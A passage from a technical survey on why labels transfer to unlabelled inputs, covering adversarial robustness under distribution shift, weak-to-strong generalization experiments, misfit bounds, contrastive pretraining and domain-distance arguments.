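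An experiment by Yi and colleagues is a better test of whether reused features help with label transfer. They pretrained networks on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on labelled, clean CIFAR-10 images, and tested them on corrupted images, for which the networks had no labels. With ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy was 69.7% after standard pretraining and 70.7% after adversarial pretraining. This 1-point difference is far smaller than the 14 points Salman and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 with frozen features and new labels.

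### How much robustness survives the shift

The transfer argument can extend more than one permitted change from the labelled data only if the classifier is also robust at the new inputs. Li and colleagues tested whether 706 networks stayed robust on newly collected datasets and on images with common corruptions. They attacked these images with the same size of change that the networks had trained against. Compared with the original test images, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, 20 points for those trained with a limit on the total change, and 27 points for ImageNet networks.

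These figures overstate the loss of robustness in the sense that matters for label transfer, because accuracy under attack also falls when the network simply makes more mistakes. The share of images that a network gets right but not robustly is a better measure. These are four of the CIFAR-10 networks, with the original test images before each arrow and the shifted ones after it:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right but not robust |
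|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with generated extra images | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 22.5% → 31.6% |
| Robust self-training | 89.6% → 71.5% | 59.8% → 36.7% | 29.8% → 34.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 32.3% → 34.9% |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 40.0% → 39.6% |

The best network's accuracy under attack fell by 26.3 points, of which 17.2 reflect the fall in ordinary accuracy. Its robustness also fell, with attacks succeeding on 24% of correctly classified images in the original test set and 42% after the shift. Since ρ is at least 0.316 on the shifted images, no transfer bound could guarantee an error below 31.6% there, although the actual error was 24.0%.

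Improving a classifier's robustness on the original images also improves its robustness on shifted images, but by less. The relationship is linear under most shifts, and Li and colleagues extended the trend to a hypothetical network with perfect accuracy under attack on the original images. They predicted that its accuracy under attack on shifted images would be 66% for CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit on the attack, and only 43% for ImageNet. For ImageNet, a gain of 10 points on the original images brings a gain of about 1 point on images with fog. Most of the techniques they tried, including adversarial training combined with a method designed for distribution shift, barely improved on the trend.

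Newer models can fail in ways that a single attack success rate doesn't show. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests object detectors and vision-language models, which find an object from a description in words, against adversarial patches placed in driving scenes. The attack success rate against the vision-language model InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to 35.4% on a new driving dataset. But nearly all of the earlier failures were omissions, in which the model reported no object, and a system that uses its output can notice those. Other failures, such as reporting the wrong object or the wrong place, rose from about 1% to 31%. These figures describe how attacks carry over to new scenes and don't compare adversarially trained models with ordinary ones.

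### Wider neighbourhoods

A defender of the theory can reply that bounded pixel changes are the wrong changes to train against. If the models were trained to be robust to changes like those that separate old inputs from new ones, the labels might transfer to the new inputs.

Li and colleagues tested several alternatives on CIFAR-10. The table's last column gives accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from the trend among other networks.

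| Changes used in training | Original images | Shifted images | Difference from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 83.4% | 64.6% | −1.1 |
| Colours | 93.4% | 78.0% | +2.8 |
| Slight warping | 86.2% | 66.8% | −1.6 |
| Distance in another network's features | 71.6% | 57.1% | +2.3 |
| Pixel values, colours and warping | 86.8% | 70.7% | +1.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that none of these handles the shifts significantly better than pixel changes do. The comparison is imperfect, because the network trained on pixel changes was smaller than the others. None of these neighbourhoods extends to pictures of different objects. Recolouring or slightly warping a picture of a cat does not produce a different cat, so groups of images may still have few neighbours in the new data.

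Robustness also depends heavily on the kind of change. Across the CIFAR-10 networks with a per-pixel limit, robustness to pixel changes had almost no correlation with robustness to warping or to one of the attacks based on network features. An engineer who trains a network against one kind of change therefore cannot count on it being robust to another.

Adversarial training has given better results with neighbourhoods chosen for the task. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) report an improvement on new recordings. They trained against attacks on the network's output and against attacks on its embedding, its internal representation of a sound.

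*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) goes further and learns the neighbourhood from data. A generative model learns how a natural condition changes an image, and the classifier trains against the worst image this model can produce from each training image. On tasks with difficult natural conditions, this classifier was as much as 20 to 30 points more accurate than adversarially robust classifiers. Those classifiers may be a weak baseline, since pixel-based training lowers accuracy under some conditions, as Yi and colleagues found for fog. But the size of the gain supports the reply about neighbourhoods.

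The method has to learn each kind of variation from examples, so it doesn't help with conditions nobody foresaw. But the examples don't have to come from the task itself. The work reports that a model of variation learned on one dataset can be used on others without retraining, and that several such models can be combined.

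## Weak-to-strong learning and explanations without robustness

Students often outperform their teachers in experiments where nobody trains for robustness or measures it. The best-known examples come from weak-to-strong learning, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this setup to study a problem in supervising AI. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the outputs, but if a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run. The covered region here contains the outputs people can judge, probably with some mistakes, and the uncovered region contains the rest.

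### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues couldn't test superhuman models, so they let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. For each task they

1. fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels and had it label new examples,
2. fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, and
3. fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do.

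They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy from the third step. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a simple remedy |
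|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student | Training a chain of models of increasing size helped, especially for large students |
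| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | The chain of models did not help |

The confidence loss rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. It resembles the entropy term in VADA, but it involves no neighbours and doesn't reward stable answers.

These percentages are from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strong student. Shin and colleagues later used the same design with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model teaching an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) applied it to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. All these experiments still differ from the real problem in two ways that Burns and colleagues point out. Pretraining data already contain many human-level answers, which may make good performance unusually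 easy to bring out. Future models may also be much better at imitating human judgement, including its mistakes, than these students were at imitating a small model.

The experiments also differ from label transfer because the teacher labelled every example the student trained on, and the test examples came from the same datasets. They therefore show pseudolabel correction and have no uncovered region. Burns and colleagues describe a setting closer to label transfer, easy-to-hard generalization, in which the teacher labels easy examples reliably and the hard ones have no labels.

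### Why the student doesn't copy its teacher

With unlimited training data, a large network trained to fit its teacher's labels should reproduce them, and the gap recovered would be zero. The students did start to copy their teachers' labels. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that peak requires true labels.

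In the expansion bounds, the student corrects wrong pseudolabels because fitting them conflicts with staying robust. Short training, rather than a lack of capacity, presumably keeps a network this large from fitting them, so the family of classifiers in the theorems would have to be those that short training can reach. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with the teacher's mistakes and, in initial tests, that mistakes that were harder to imitate led to better students. Both results are consistent with the robustness explanation, but also with any other explanation in which something discourages the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

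One such account is that the student already knows the task and the labels only indicate which task is wanted. On many tasks, giving the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. This account doesn't need robustness, and it predicts little improvement over the teacher on a task that pretraining did not prepare the student for. The robustness account still predicts improvement on such a task if the student is stable and the classes expand.

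### Inputs with an easy and a hard pattern

Shin and colleagues attribute the student's improvement to overlap inputs, which contain both an easy pattern and a hard one that only the student can use. In a film review, the easy pattern might be the word "incredible" and the hard one a remark about queuing to see the film again.

The calculation is simple for a linear student. Suppose its weights are the average of label times input, as in Carmon and colleagues' Gaussian model. Let overlap inputs make up a share p of the data, and let the teacher be wrong on a share e of them, for reasons unrelated to the hard pattern. On inputs with only the hard pattern, the teacher guesses at random. Those inputs add nothing to the weights on average, so the student's weights on the hard pattern are

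p(1 − 2e) × the pattern's average value in the positive class.

With p = 0.2 and e = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.16, which is enough given plenty of data. The student then classifies the hard-only inputs well, even though the labels it was given for them were random.

This student doesn't have to be adversarially robust. Suppose the hard pattern consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.05 in positive inputs and −0.05 in negative ones. The sum for a positive input averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100, so a student that weights the numbers equally is wrong about 3 times in 10 million. But an opponent who can change each number by 0.1 can move the sum by 1,000, which reverses practically every answer. ρ is then close to 1, so Theorem B.3 gives no useful limit on the student's error, even though the student is nearly perfect on unaltered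 inputs.

If the neighbourhood contains only changes that add or remove the easy pattern, a student that relies mainly on the hard pattern will usually keep its answer, and so be robust to those changes. Learning the hard pattern doesn't require stability under small arbitrary changes, although Shin and colleagues' theorem does assume average-case robustness. The robustness and overlap accounts compete only if the neighbourhood is fixed in advance. If it is defined as paraphrases, a student that changes its answer under many of them but does well on reviews with only the hard pattern would be evidence for the overlap account.

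To test their idea, Shin and colleagues needed a way to detect overlap inputs. Their algorithm labels inputs as hard-only if the teacher has low confidence on them. From the remaining inputs, it selects as overlap inputs those whose representations have a large inner product with the representation of some hard-only input. They then varied the share of detected overlap inputs in the training data from 0 to 100% on 19 language datasets and 9 weak-supervision datasets. Students generally improved as the share rose. They could do worse than the teacher when the share was too low, but came close to a student trained on true labels when it was high enough.

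The experiment cannot separate the effect of overlap from that of expansion, because the algorithm selects inputs that resemble hard-only inputs, and the selected inputs are also the most likely to be neighbours of hard-only inputs under a distance in the representation. On datasets with few overlap inputs, a high share of them also meant a smaller training set. A synthetic experiment avoids the detection problem because its patterns are known. In that experiment, the student's gain over the teacher came mainly from hard-only inputs, as the theory predicts. But the researchers did not vary the student's robustness, so the result doesn't show whether robustness matters.

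### Misfit between student and teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's improvement without neighbours or robustness. They consider tasks where the answer is a number. Let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between the outputs of f and g. The misfit is D(student, teacher), the error that remains after the student has fitted the teacher's labels as well as it can. Their main theorem is

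D(student, truth) ≤ D(teacher, truth) − D(student, teacher).

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The theorem assumes that the set of functions the student can learn includes the true function and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when the student trains only a linear final layer on a fixed representation.

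The proof is geometric. Training picks as the student the allowed function closest to the teacher. The truth is also allowed, and so is every function on the straight line between the student and the truth. None of these functions is closer to the teacher than the student is, so the angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and to the truth is at least 90 degrees. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

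Charikar and colleagues report that the gain closely matched the misfit in their experiments. They suggest choosing the teacher whose error minus the misfit is lowest. When the student can only approximate the truth, or the data are finite, the bound has extra terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the sample grows.

For pseudolabel correction, the two theories treat disagreement in opposite ways. In Theorem B.1, more disagreement with the pseudolabels raises the limit on the student's error, whereas in the misfit theorem it lowers the limit. They don't contradict each other, because the misfit theorem applies only to the best-fitting function in a set that contains the truth. A student that disagrees at random does not qualify. Nor is all disagreement a gain in practice. In the film-review experiment of Lang and colleagues, the pseudolabels were wrong on 33% of the covered positive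 reviews, and the student's disagreement there reached 29%, but its true error reached 35%. (This isn't a counterexample, since the misfit theorem concerns squared error averaged over all the training data.)

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to other measures of error, including the cross-entropy commonly used to train classifiers. For non-convex sets of models, they analyse weighted averages of k models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds for classification. It concludes that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long.

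These averages are over the inputs the student trains on, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain label transfer. Suppose a linear student's weight on one feature is off by 0.5, and the feature's average square is 0.01 among covered inputs and 1 among uncovered ones. That mistake adds 0.0025 to the squared error on covered inputs and 0.25 on uncovered ones, so a good guarantee on covered inputs is compatible with a hundred times as much error elsewhere.

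We could test the two accounts on the covered inputs by comparing two students that have the same misfit but differ in robustness. If the misfit theorem's conditions hold, it guarantees the same minimum gain for both students, while the expansion bounds guarantee a larger minimum gain for the more robust one.

### Links between domains in a pretrained representation

Contrastive pretraining uses unlabelled data to train a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same input and different features to unrelated inputs. HaoChen et al. (*Beyond Separability*, 2022) and Shen et al. (2022) attribute label transfer to the links this training creates between classes and domains.

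For a simple case, take four equally common groups of reviews, one for each combination of positive or negative and covered or uncovered. A random neighbour of any review falls into the groups as follows:

| Group of the neighbour | Share |
|---|---|
| Same class, same region | 91% |
| Same class, other region | 3% |
| Other class, same region | 5% |
| Other class, other region | 1% |

Suppose pretraining makes the similarity between two groups' features proportional to these shares, and a classifier scores each review by its similarity to the labelled positive reviews minus its similarity to the labelled negative ones. A covered positive review then scores 91 − 5 = 86, and an uncovered one scores 3 − 1 = 2. The second score is much lower but still positive, so the label transfers. Labels transfer whenever links between the covered and uncovered regions join reviews of the same class more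 often than reviews of different classes.

With this neighbourhood, even the average-case bounds give no guarantee for the correct classifier. The classifier changes its answer on 6% of every review's neighbours, so η must be at least 0.06. Only 3% of an uncovered review's links go to covered reviews of its class, so the opponent in the definition of robust expansion can delete all of those links.

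If we keep only the links between the two regions, 75% join points of the same class and 25% join points of different classes. The correct classifier is then 0.25-robust, and the opponent can delete at most a third of the useful links. A guarantee is possible again, but it requires that links between the regions join the same class more often than different ones, as in the contrastive account.

So the two accounts can predict transfer on the same data, as we might expect from Lang and colleagues' remark that expansion and contrastive pretraining both depend on spectral properties of the same graph. But they explain the transfer differently. In the contrastive account, a simple classifier transfers because of how pretraining arranges the features. Inputs with similar features usually get the same answer, so the classifier has some average-case robustness, but it need not be robust in the worst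 case.

One could separate the robustness and contrastive explanations by testing a student that is stable under the chosen changes but whose pretraining never linked inputs by those changes. If it transfers labels well, the contrastive account cannot explain why. Robustness is the weaker explanation if a contrastively pretrained student transfers labels well even though its answers are unstable under those changes. The film-review experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because its sentence embeddings came from contrastive training.

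### The distance between two domains

An older explanation compares the covered and uncovered regions by how much classifiers disagree in each. Let F be the family of classifiers being trained, and let Δ be the largest value of

|err(f, g | S) − err(f, g | T)|

over all pairs f and g in F. Lang and colleagues call this the FΔF distance and trace it to work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2006. (Some definitions double it.) If g is a classifier in F that does well in both regions, then

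err(f, y | T) ≤ err(f, g | T) + err(g, y | T)
≤ err(f, g | S) + Δ + err(g, y | T)
≤ err(f, y | S) + Δ + err(g, y | S) + err(g, y | T).

So f is nearly as accurate on uncovered inputs as on covered ones if Δ is small and some classifier in the family is accurate on both. This argument doesn't use robustness. It doesn't use pseudolabels either, so bounding the first term requires handling their errors separately. An advantage is that one can estimate Δ from finite unlabelled samples.

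Lang and colleagues suggest, "in an imprecise sense", that Δ is small when every classifier in F is robust and the data expand well. The one-step proof makes half of this precise. Suppose f and g give different answers at an uncovered input and are both robust there. They must then also disagree at each of its covered neighbours. If each is robust on all but a share ρ of T, and the groups on which they robustly disagree expand to S with factor c, then

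err(f, g | T) ≤ 2ρ + max(q, err(f, g | S)/c).

With ρ = 0.02, c = 0.8 and a disagreement of 10% on S, the disagreement on T is at most 16.5%. Robustness and expansion therefore limit how far the disagreement on T can exceed that on S, which is the direction that matters for transfer. But both would have to hold throughout the family, whereas Theorem B.3 requires robustness only of the classifier that training returns.

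One classifier in the bag-of-words family answers "positive" if a review contains "incredible" or "horrible" and "negative" otherwise. Another always answers "negative". They disagree on every covered review and on no uncovered one, so Δ is 1 and the bound is useless. Yet the family also contains a classifier that gets 85% of reviews right. If consistency training found a robust classifier that accurate, the expansion bounds might explain its success but Δ could not. The distance account would instead gain support from a family with a small Δ whose students transfer labels well but often change their answers under paraphrase.

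### Accurate students that attacks can still fool

In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test the adversarial version of the robustness account more directly, using vision-language models, which process both images and text. They find that standard weak-to-strong training aligns a strong model with its teacher on unaltered inputs but typically fails to pass on adversarial robustness. They attribute this to the absence of adversarial examples in the training data. Their method adds robustness by reweighting the training examples and refining the weak model's guidance.

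This result counts against worst-case robustness as a general explanation of weak-to-strong learning, since the students learn from their teachers but remain vulnerable to attacks. Average-case robustness could still be an explanation. The result also doesn't show that robustness would be useless for label transfer, since the method was designed to resist attacks.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) uses "expansion" for a property of the trained network, whereas the theory's within-class expansion is a property of the data. Expansion here means the growth, during training, of the regions around training inputs in which the network's answer stays the same. The paper measures it by moving in a straight line from a training image towards a test image and checking whether the answer changes on the way. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, about 89% of such lines from training images of the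 predicted class reached the test image without the answer changing.

The paper also presents two results as evidence that these regions cause good generalisation. Training the digit network to classify randomly perturbed images correctly raised test accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0%, and training it to misclassify them lowered accuracy to 75.2%. The first result modestly supports consistency under small changes. The second is hard to interpret, because training a network to give wrong answers near every training image would probably damage it whatever role stable regions play.

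None of these experiments used weak labels or left part of the classes unlabelled, so the paper is only slightly relevant to label transfer. A straight line between two digits also passes through blends of them that may never occur in the data, so it is not a chain of neighbours in the theory's sense. The most relevant finding is that stable regions also form around wrong answers. Even when the network was trained on random labels, its answer stayed the same along 17% of the lines to correctly classified test images and 24% of the lines to misclassified ones.
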